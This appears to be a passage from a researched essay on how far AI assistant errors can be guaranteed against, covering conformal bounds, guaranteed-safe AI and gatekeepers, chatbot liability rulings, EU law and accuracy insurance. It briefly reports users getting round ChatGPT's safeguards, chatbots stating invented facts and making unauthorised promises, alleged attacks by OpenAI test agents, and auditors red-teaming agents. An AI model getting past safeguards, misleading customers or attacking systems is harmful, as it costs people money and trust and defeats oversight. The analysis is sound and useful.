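The largest model Kotte tested had an error rate of 24% when finding names in news text. To bring that below 10%, any valid method must decline at least 15.6% of cases. The smallest model had an error rate of 42%, which raised the minimum to 35.6%. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, and the minimum was 78%. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The most successful of three methods could certify only 80 of them at strict targets.

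The results were worse when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, which breaks exchangeability. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such tests. A shop's customers usually change less abruptly, but their questions do change over time. An attacker deliberately breaks exchangeability by choosing questions unlike those in the calibration set. VALID's bound still holds against such an attacker, but it doesn't guarantee that an on-topic answer is right.

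A conformal guarantee also depends on how the calibration set was graded. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied models that turn a question into a database query. The usual grader runs the model's query and a reference query on one database and checks whether the results match. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence, so this grader accepts some wrong answers. Liu and colleagues used this grader to calibrate a system to a target of 10% wrong answers, then asked two database experts to judge the answers without seeing the automatic grades. By the experts' judgement, the rate was 20.0% with one model and 17.2% with another.

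A stricter grader, which compared the queries on several databases, also disagreed with the experts, rejecting many answers that they accepted and accepting some that they rejected. Faulty reference queries in the benchmark caused some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions had one. The mathematics worked as intended in each case, but it could only control the rate of answers that the grader marked wrong.

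### Why nobody can prove "never harmful"

Both kinds of guarantee need a definition of failure. VALID needs a set of forbidden replies, and conformal methods need a grader. A proof that an open-ended assistant is never harmful would need a definition of harm that software can apply to every possible reply.

In 2023, a supermarket's AI meal planner suggested a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas. The same list of ingredients would be a useful warning on a page about cleaning safely. Whether the words cause harm depends on who reads them, what that person already knows and what they do next, and none of this is in the text.

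*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A robust definition of harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, because the result of taking advice can depend on almost any fact about the person and their circumstances. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the chatbot works. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

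Instead of harm, developers can measure something easier, such as whether a reply names a dangerous chemical. But a substitute that tracks harm in normal conditions often stops doing so once a system is optimised against it. A model trained to avoid a list of chemical names could learn to use brand names instead.

A separate filter doesn't remove the difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient outside filter can block harmful content in general.

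### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue for much wider use of formal guarantees. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

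Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't give high confidence, especially against people who are looking for failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Other kinds of engineering became safer as theory improved. For example, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while the later failure rate was below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues think that if AI systems become as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants, their developers should have to meet standards at least as strict.

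Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a developer following the proposal would still have to convince people that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort directly on working out what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system stays safe. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million per step gives a bound of 99.9%, but one in a thousand gives only 37%.

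Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, adds that a world model can be correct without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Ammann claims that the approach deserves serious investment, but not that it is certain to succeed or that it would deal with every risk from AI.

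This works well for temperatures but is much harder to apply to people who read an assistant's replies. A critic commenting on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could construct such a cautious model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a set of possible human behaviours in the world model and proving safety for each of them. But if that set includes a reader who mixes the chemicals, the verifier has to reject the cleaning warning along with the recipe. Excluding that reader would let the warning through, but the proof wouldn't cover them.

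Another commenter complained that supporters describe closed, well-understood settings when discussing feasibility, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing that the approach is needed. That is a fair criticism of the wider ambition. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the proof writing, and AI systems now write long, machine-checked proofs in mathematics. The group also expected AI to help suggest specifications and find flaws in them, but neither kind of help would settle what people should count as harm.

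The proposal is much more convincing in closed settings. One of its examples is translating a program from one programming language to another, where the specification is mainly that both versions do the same thing. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives the example of machines that make DNA. He suggests that a safety board list the permitted sequences, so that software wouldn't have to work out which ones are dangerous. A simple program between the AI and the machine, called a gatekeeper, would block everything not on the list. Engineers would have to prove things only about the gatekeeper, however complicated the AI was.

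The shop could do the same with its refunds. If the assistant can issue refunds itself, a few lines of ordinary code can block any refund for a purchase more than 30 days old. As long as that code is correct and the assistant can't bypass it, no prompt can make the assistant issue a refund after 30 days. The code doesn't control what the assistant writes, though, so the assistant could still tell a customer that she has 90 days to ask for a refund.

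## The Air Canada chatbot and liability for wrong answers

If the shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat, and she misses the real deadline as a result, she can ask a court to make the shop pay. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided a similar case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the wrong answer also gave a customer 90 days to request a refund.

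### One wrong answer about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the bereavement policy did not apply once travel was complete.

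Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused to pay it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada had to take reasonable care to make sure its statements to customers were accurate and not misleading.

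Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the linked page gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff (its standard contract with passengers) but never gave the tribunal a copy.

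The tribunal awarded C$650.88, its figure for the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The tribunal made two addition errors of C$10 each, both at Moffatt's expense. When added correctly, its own figures for fares and taxes give damages of C$670.88.

The tribunal didn't have figures on how often the chatbot was right, and didn't need them. For Air Canada to be liable, it was enough that Moffatt had reasonably relied on one wrong answer and lost money as a result. Moffatt would still have paid too much for the flights if the chatbot had answered the previous 9,999 questions correctly.

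A failure rate might have helped the defence, though. The standard was reasonable care, not perfection, so an airline could in principle show that it had tested its chatbot on questions about bereavement fares and corrected the errors. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal found the airline negligent without examining any testing.

The decision has limited legal weight. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. It operates online and handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The chatbot may not have been a machine-learning system, since Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), called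 the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

### Later rulings in Germany, China and the United States

The closest later case is from Germany, where Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor had a specialist qualification, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

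The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify in May 2026, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, and that its source material contained nothing false about the doctors. The court held that the answers were the company's own conduct, because the company had put the chatbot on its website and could control it. As proof of that control, the judges cited how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after the complaint, using a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

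Aesthetify also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The court did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The order is stricter than an error budget because it doesn't treat any number of false answers as acceptable. The filter is a sensible response, although it presumably also stops the chatbot from mentioning any real specialists at Aesthetify. The law firm Härting points out in *A chatbot gone astray* that companies can hardly foresee every answer when they set up a chatbot, so the ruling leaves them with an unpredictable risk. According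 to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as possible signs that courts are "effectively" applying strict liability, or liability without fault. That fairly describes the results but not the law in both cases, because the Canadian tribunal found negligence. German law does not require fault for an order to stop a misleading practice.

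Two other German courts have ruled against companies that both make AI systems and offer them to the public. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). In the other case, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly liable (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that users could check the linked sources. The court answered that the summaries were self-contained statements, and that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked sites had never made the claims (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).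 The order is only an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026), and Google plans to appeal.

A Chinese court took a different approach. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user information about a university campus that didn't exist, repeated the claim when he objected, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, and the judgment is now final, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

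The court classed the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault. The developer had met its duties by warning users clearly and taking measures to make answers reliable, according to Li Qiuling's report for the *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026). The chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding, because software cannot make a legal promise and the developer had not authorised it. The judges also worried that strict liability could hinder innovation (Sixth Tone, *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*).

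The user would probably have lost in British Columbia too. The false information had not affected his decisions, whereas Moffatt had bought tickets because of the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer. The legal difference is that the Hangzhou court accepted warnings and reasonable accuracy measures as sufficient care, while the Hamm court thought the company should have prevented a false answer to such an obvious question.

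An American court also gave weight to warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. It also refused to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligence in itself, since that would amount to strict liability. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* identifies the same issue in cases from three countries, which is whether providers must eliminate such errors or only take reasonable steps to reduce them. A provider could use a measured failure rate as evidence only under the second rule.

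### Declared accuracy under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery.

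The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act does not specify an appropriate number. A company that sells software for screening job applicants could declare that it classifies 92% of a test set correctly, and a regulator would have to judge whether that is good enough. The buyer gets no service credit if the figure is only 85% for its own applicants. Regulators can fine a provider that breaks the rules, but the declaration is closer to a published service level indicator than to an agreement. It still gives the buyer a number to cite in a dispute, which AI providers' general terms do not. The shop's refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so nobody would have to declare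 its accuracy.

### When a rare error makes software defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. To get compensation, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when the claimant shows that it is likely.

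Moffatt could not have used this law because it does not cover purely financial losses, such as those caused by a wrong refund period. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files, so it is relevant to errors such as a lethal dose.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it keeps learning after release. They must also consider the product's state when it left the maker's control. Software makers often keep that control by issuing updates, so an update can make a previously safe product defective.

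The directive does not set a failure rate, so it doesn't settle whether a model that recommends a dangerous dose once in a million answers is defective. Older case law gives some support for calling such a model defective. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the previous directive to blood infected with hepatitis C. Few bags carried the virus, and the judge treated the infection as unavoidable, but he still found the infected blood defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), however, another English judge thought the ease of avoiding a risk could matter in deciding whether a product is defective.

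A provider would reply that an infected bag differs from the other bags, while every copy of a model is the same. On this view, a rare wrong answer is more like a known side effect of a useful medicine, and the provider has warned users about it. Warnings do affect what people are entitled to expect, but the directive's preamble states that a maker can't escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

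The provider might also argue that a wrong answer is information, not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information as such. A claimant would answer that the software produced the dose, and that software is now a product.

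The claimant's answer is strong if the software controls an insulin pump or if its maker sells it for calculating doses. Even one failure in a million could then fall short of the safety that patients are entitled to expect. The claimant's answer is weaker if somebody asks a general chatbot about a medicine. No court has applied the new rules yet.

### The theory behind the states' suits

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Under this theory, the states need to show that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI told the public. California's November 2026 suit concerns an attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los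 Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI was careless because inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

Neither theory requires a failure rate, but either side could use one as evidence. A provider that had published its measured rate of harmful replies would be harder to accuse of deception, but its opponents could cite the figure as proof that it knew about the harm.

### How liability differs from a guarantee

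A customer can claim an uptime credit, at a rate set in advance, without having suffered any harm. Liability compensates people only after a loss, and only if they can prove their case. The payment depends on the loss rather than the price of the service. Moffatt recovered about 40% of the price of the tickets, while a credit based on the cost of one chatbot reply would probably have been less than a cent.

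A company can still put a price on its liability. If an assistant sends *N* replies a year, a share *p* of them mislead a customer, a share *c* of those customers claim, and the average payment is *L*, the expected yearly cost is

N · p · c · L.

Suppose the shop's assistant sends a million replies a year, one reply in 10,000 misleads a customer, and 5% of those customers claim $100 each. The expected cost is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × $100 = $500 a year. Making the assistant ten times more reliable would save the shop $450 a year, which wouldn't pay for much grading. Few people will pursue a small sum for 15 months, as Moffatt did. Liability is therefore a weak incentive to prevent small, common errors. It is a much stronger incentive to prevent severe ones. If one reply in a million led to a death and a successful claim for $5 million, the expected cost would be $5 million a year.

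A disclaimer can reduce a guarantee to almost nothing, but it might not remove liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract term cannot exclude or limit a maker's liability to an injured person. Canadian law is less clear, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, and a well-drafted term might have protected it. A provider's disclaimer of accuracy is part of its contract with the shop, and the shop's customers never agreed to it. They can sue the shop, which may be unable to recover the money from the provider. Some insurers now offer cover for such losses.

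### Whether providers should bear the loss

Courts have mostly placed the loss on the deployer, the company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers. Aesthetify was responsible even though it said another firm had built and trained its chatbot. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes an essay in which the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders defend this principle. They argue that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that a company would be responsible for the mistakes of human writers it hired.

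The deployer can often prevent an error most easily. A shop, for example, knows its refund period and can write it into the model's instructions, or block any reply that gives a different number. If model providers had to pay for every loss, they would have to raise prices for all customers, including those for whom errors do no harm, or refuse to serve hospitals and law firms. The Hangzhou court's concern about innovation applies most strongly to this kind of provider liability, because a provider has limited control over any single answer.

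But some errors are cheaper for the provider to prevent. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 1,000 shops $400 a year, and removing it would cost $50,000. No shop would pay for the repair, even if it could make one, but the provider would if it bore the combined annual loss of $400,000. A small shop might also go bankrupt before it could compensate someone for a serious injury.

A rule could divide the loss according to who could have prevented it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told the newspaper Legal Daily (2026) that courts should distinguish the duties of model providers, deployers and tool suppliers. California took a small step in this direction in 2025 with AB 316. According to DLA Piper, the law stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused harm autonomously, but lets them argue about each party's share of the fault. Under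 the EU directive, the manufacturers of a product and of a defective component can both be liable to an injured person, and can then settle their shares between themselves.

This seems the best arrangement for financial losses too. The customer would claim from the shop, which she knows, and the shop could recover the money from the provider if the model had ignored correct instructions. The hard part would be proving the cause. Aesthetify told the court that nobody could determine whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had produced the false answer. The judges held the company responsible whatever the cause, but a court dividing the loss between a shop and its provider would have to establish it. With a pinned version of the model and a full record of the instructions, an expert could ask the model the same question a thousand times, first with the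 shop's instructions and then with corrected ones, and compare how often it gave the wrong answer.

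## Insurance that pays when a model misses its accuracy target

A shop and its provider could avoid much of that argument over causes by agreeing on an error rate in advance and paying an insurer to cover errors beyond it. In February 2026, Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, and Munich Re, a German company that insures both businesses and other insurers, began offering such cover to companies that sell AI models. The vendor promises its customer a certain accuracy. If the model falls short, the vendor compensates the customer and the insurer reimburses the vendor, up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Other policies still cover outages. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, said that this product "isn't about system uptime" but about whether outputs are accurate (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

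Souter notes in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* that nobody has to allege negligence. Moffatt, by contrast, had to prove it against Air Canada. Unlike an uptime credit, which depends on what the service cost, the insurance payment depends on what the customer lost. This makes the insurance the closest thing on sale to a guarantee of behaviour. Munich Re has sold similar cover since 2018, now under the name aiSure. Few customers bought the first policy, according to Carrier Management (2022).

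### Setting the threshold and the payout

Each policy has its own threshold. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Bertram gives the examples of a property valuation within 10% of the eventual sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a tool that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* outlines how the company assesses a model in two steps. It first examines how the vendor collected the data, trained the model and plans to monitor and update it. It then uses records of past predictions and outcomes to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. In the talk *Insuring AI*, Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel (2023) adds that the review covers stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Michael Berger, then head of the company's AI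 insurance team, told the research firm Emerj that Munich Re uses the records to work out a probability distribution for the accuracy figure and chooses a threshold based on it. The guarantee applies only to uses that the parties have specified.

Insurance for language models needs tighter conditions. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* calls for a single specified task, limits on the topics and format of queries, a representative test sample, and a clear definition of false or harmful output. The shop's refund assistant could meet these conditions, but a general chatbot could not.

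Another advantage of most models in Munich Re's published examples is that later events eventually show whether their predictions were right. A house sells for a certain price, a cardholder disputes a payment, or a borrower stops paying. The vendor records each prediction and compares it with the outcome, so nobody has to grade the predictions by hand. The measurement period must be long enough for the outcomes to arrive, which can take weeks for a disputed payment and years for a loan. If a model tells a customer the wrong refund period, however, the error may never be discovered unless someone reads the conversation.

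A policy can pay for every error or only once the error rate crosses a threshold, as Berger explains in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024). Barker, a company that values luxury goods used as security for loans, offers a guarantee of the first type. It pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers what Barker owes, according to Munich Re's *aiSure* page. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a guarantee of 100% accuracy for a system that finds faults in solar panels. Such a guarantee is possible even if the system sometimes misses a fault, because somebody pays for each miss.

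When a policy sets an accuracy threshold, the payment grows with the shortfall below it. Suppose a vendor guarantees 95% accuracy over 10,000 decisions and the model gets 9,450 right. The model has made 50 more errors than the guarantee allows, so if each costs the customer $1,000, the policy pays $50,000. If the policy paid a fixed sum instead, a vendor that barely met the threshold could collect the full amount by reporting one extra error.

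Mosaic calls its cover "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays a set amount when a measurement, such as wind speed, passes a given level. Under Mosaic's cover, a measurement also determines whether the insurer pays, but the amount depends on the loss.

### MKIII's loan model

MKIII is an American start-up whose model helps credit unions and small banks predict which borrowers will default. The model uses over 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on more than five million loan records, according to Munich Re's *Case Study*. Munich Re covers losses that MKIII incurs when the predictions are inaccurate. Armilla AI (2025), a specialist AI insurance agency, tested the same model and issued a separate warranty, which pays for verified losses if accuracy falls below thresholds that Armilla has checked. Neither company's announcement gives the threshold, the measurement period or the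 payout formula.

The cover matters to lenders mainly because it reduces the capital they must hold against their loans. According to MKIII figures that Lucas reports in *AI makes mistakes?*, lenders have together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions in cover, which would let them make hundreds of millions in home loans.

Lucas also reports that the insurance pays only for "excess errors" by the model, not for defaults caused by interest rates, the wider economy or new regulation. That distinction is hard to apply. Suppose the model predicts 100 defaults among 5,000 loans, the policy pays for any beyond 120, and 150 borrowers default. At $20,000 per default, the insurer would owe $600,000 for the extra 30. But if defaults rose by 25% at all lenders that year, adjusting for the economy would raise the prediction to 125 and, with the same 20% margin, the threshold to 150.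 The insurer would then owe nothing.

Munich Re's product page describes the cover more broadly, as including data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior", which a recession would certainly cause. The two descriptions may refer to different policies, since Lucas's account of excess errors comes from Armilla's chief executive. Either way, the contract has to specify how to separate the model's mistakes from the effects of a bad economy, or the parties will be back to arguing about causes.

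### Pricing chance and drift

A model can miss its target by chance, if it gets an unusual number of hard cases, or through drift, which is a fall in its true accuracy. Prosiegel distinguishes two forms of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a lender starts to serve younger borrowers. In concept drift, the right answers for the same inputs change, as when the kinds of borrowers who used to repay start to default.

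The number of errors in *n* independent decisions follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance that a model falls below a 95% threshold:

| True accuracy | Chance of payment over 10,000 decisions | Chance of payment over 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | less than 0.0001% | 11% |
| 95.5% | 0.8% | 25% |
| 95% | 49% | 45% |
| 94.5% | 99% | 64% |
| 94% | over 99.9% | 80% |

Over 10,000 decisions, a model that is 96% accurate almost never triggers a payment, while one whose accuracy has fallen to 94.5% nearly always does. The insurer is therefore mostly pricing the risk that the model's accuracy will fall.

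Suppose the policy pays $1,000 for each error beyond 500. If the model stays at 96%, the expected payment is less than a cent. If the insurer thinks there is a 5% chance of a fall to 94.5% and a 1% chance of a fall to 90%, the expected payment is

0.05 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $7,500.

If the chance of the larger fall is really 2%, the figure is $12,500. A test on 10,000 cases would measure the model's present accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points, but it wouldn't show which of those two chances is right. To judge that, the insurer needs a history of how well this model and similar ones have kept their accuracy over time.

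This also explains why Munich Re can insure models with high error rates. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, told the Financial Times that the company was comfortable with error rates "from very low to high", with the premium set to match. A model that is consistently right 80% of the time is a better risk at a threshold of 78% than a 96% model whose accuracy might fall sharply.

Chance plays a larger role in Munich Re's own account of its claims than in the table. Berger described one claim involving a fraud-detection model that had received more difficult cases than its training data contained, with no systematic change in the data. In another, the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed, the client's monitoring was slow to detect this, and restoring the model took a couple of months. He knew of no claim caused by a mistake by the data scientists.

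The fraud claim fits the arithmetic if the vendor made few decisions or the hard cases came in groups. If 10,000 decisions arrive in batches of 100, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 480 independent decisions. A model with 96% accuracy would then miss a 95% target about 13% of the time. One criminal gang trying the same trick on many shops could easily produce such a batch.

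Munich Re also looks for ways to estimate errors before the outcomes arrive. Its list of pricing research includes Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, who run the conformal method in reverse. Instead of fixing an acceptable error rate in advance, they start from the model's single answer and look for the error rate that goes with it. For each of *n* calibration cases, they add up the model's probabilities from its favourite answer down to the correct one, and then rank these scores from lowest to highest. If the first score at least as high as the model's probability for its new answer has rank *γ*, the estimated chance of error is

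α = 1 − γ/(n + 1).

With 999 calibration cases and a rank of 950, the estimate is 5%. Averaging α over many new cases estimates the failure rate without needing the right answers, which would be useful for loans, where defaults can take years to appear. But the method assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set, so concept drift could make the estimate wrong without visible signs. Ghandwani and colleagues also haven't proved that the estimate errs on the cautious side.

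### Many policies on one model

Insurers normally protect themselves against a bad estimate by selling many policies whose losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, so it expects one claim a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of ten or more claims in a year is about one in 13 million, and $5 million would cover the claims in more than 99.9% of years.

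Now suppose that all 100 clients have built their products on the same language model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that an update ruins all of them at once. The insurer still expects an average of one claim a year, but it would receive 100 claims in about one year in 100 and none in the others. It needs $100 million to be sure of paying. If holding capital costs 8% a year, that adds $80,000 to the price of each policy, eight times the expected loss of $10,000. If the policies were independent, holding capital would add $4,000.

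Real clients would fall between these cases, because an update that hurts a refund assistant may not affect a fraud detector, but their losses would still be far from independent. Chubb, a large insurer, has told risk managers to expect AI losses that are more correlated.

Munich Re's 2024 paper on generative AI lists three ways an insurer can respond when the underlying model gets worse: pause the cover, change the threshold or charge more. These responses limit the insurer's losses, but pausing the cover when a supplier's model deteriorates leaves the vendor without it just when a claim has become likely. Version pinning would help by keeping clients on the old model while the insurer tests the new one.

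In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this concentration the one new problem that AI poses for insurers. They found no publicly offered product that covers one model's failure across many companies. Investors already take on hurricane risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a storm reaches a specified measurement. No such measurement has been agreed for model failures, because a trigger such as an outage or a withdrawn version may not match what customers lose. For now, Leung and colleagues expect companies to rely on indemnities from model providers and to use more than one provider.

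### Exclusions from general policies

General insurers were removing cover for AI while specialists were adding it. In 2024 Munich Re wrote that traditional policies seldom excluded AI, so a policy might cover AI losses that nobody had priced. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has since introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work. In late 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley went further, introducing what it called an absolute exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

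LaPorte reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler in August 2026 that the growing number of filings was probably a prelude to wider use of the exclusions.

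This affects even companies that never expect to claim, because business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't show they are insured, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, more than 90% saw a need to insure against the risks of generative AI, and two thirds were willing to pay more for this cover.

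Leung and colleagues tried to map what insurers say they cover. They listed 55 threats, such as made-up answers, drift and faked videos of executives, and paired each with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents, using language models to help find sources. They found no public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, 53% were covered, 28% were unclear and 20% were excluded.

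The 53% is an upper limit because the coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat a claim. Leung and colleagues didn't examine signed policies and had no data on claims. The count also doesn't measure how firm a promise is. The coders counted only 12 threats for aiSure and 44 for a product from the start-up AIUC, but aiSure's promise is tied to a number that both sides can check.

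A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered drift, which caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type. Drift can still cause losses, and Munich Re has paid at least one claim for it. Such losses may be missing from public reports because a lender has no reason to publicise that its model is slowly getting worse.

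### AIUC's certificate

*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties insurance to a safety standard for AI agents. The standard, AIUC-1, lists safeguards that an agent should have. Independent auditors then try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or act dangerously. An agent that passes can qualify for better insurance terms, as a car with airbags can. The policy covers harm such as an assistant misquoting tax rules or a sales agent exposing personal data. Leung and colleagues list its limit as $50 million.

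A discount gives vendors a more direct reason to fix faults before anyone is hurt than a disclaimer or a lawsuit does. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, points to the car insurers who built crash-test standards. But those insurers could tell from decades of claims which features saved money, and AIUC launched only in July 2025.

The audit is a form of red teaming, so it doesn't produce a failure rate as the test behind an aiSure policy does. A pass is evidence that the vendor has taken precautions, but an insurer has to use judgement to set a premium from it. AIUC would have a strong reason to keep the standard strict if it paid the claims itself. However, Leung and colleagues class AIUC with agencies that write policies for other insurers, so the strength of that reason depends on how much of AIUC's income is at risk when claims are high.

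### Rare and severe harm

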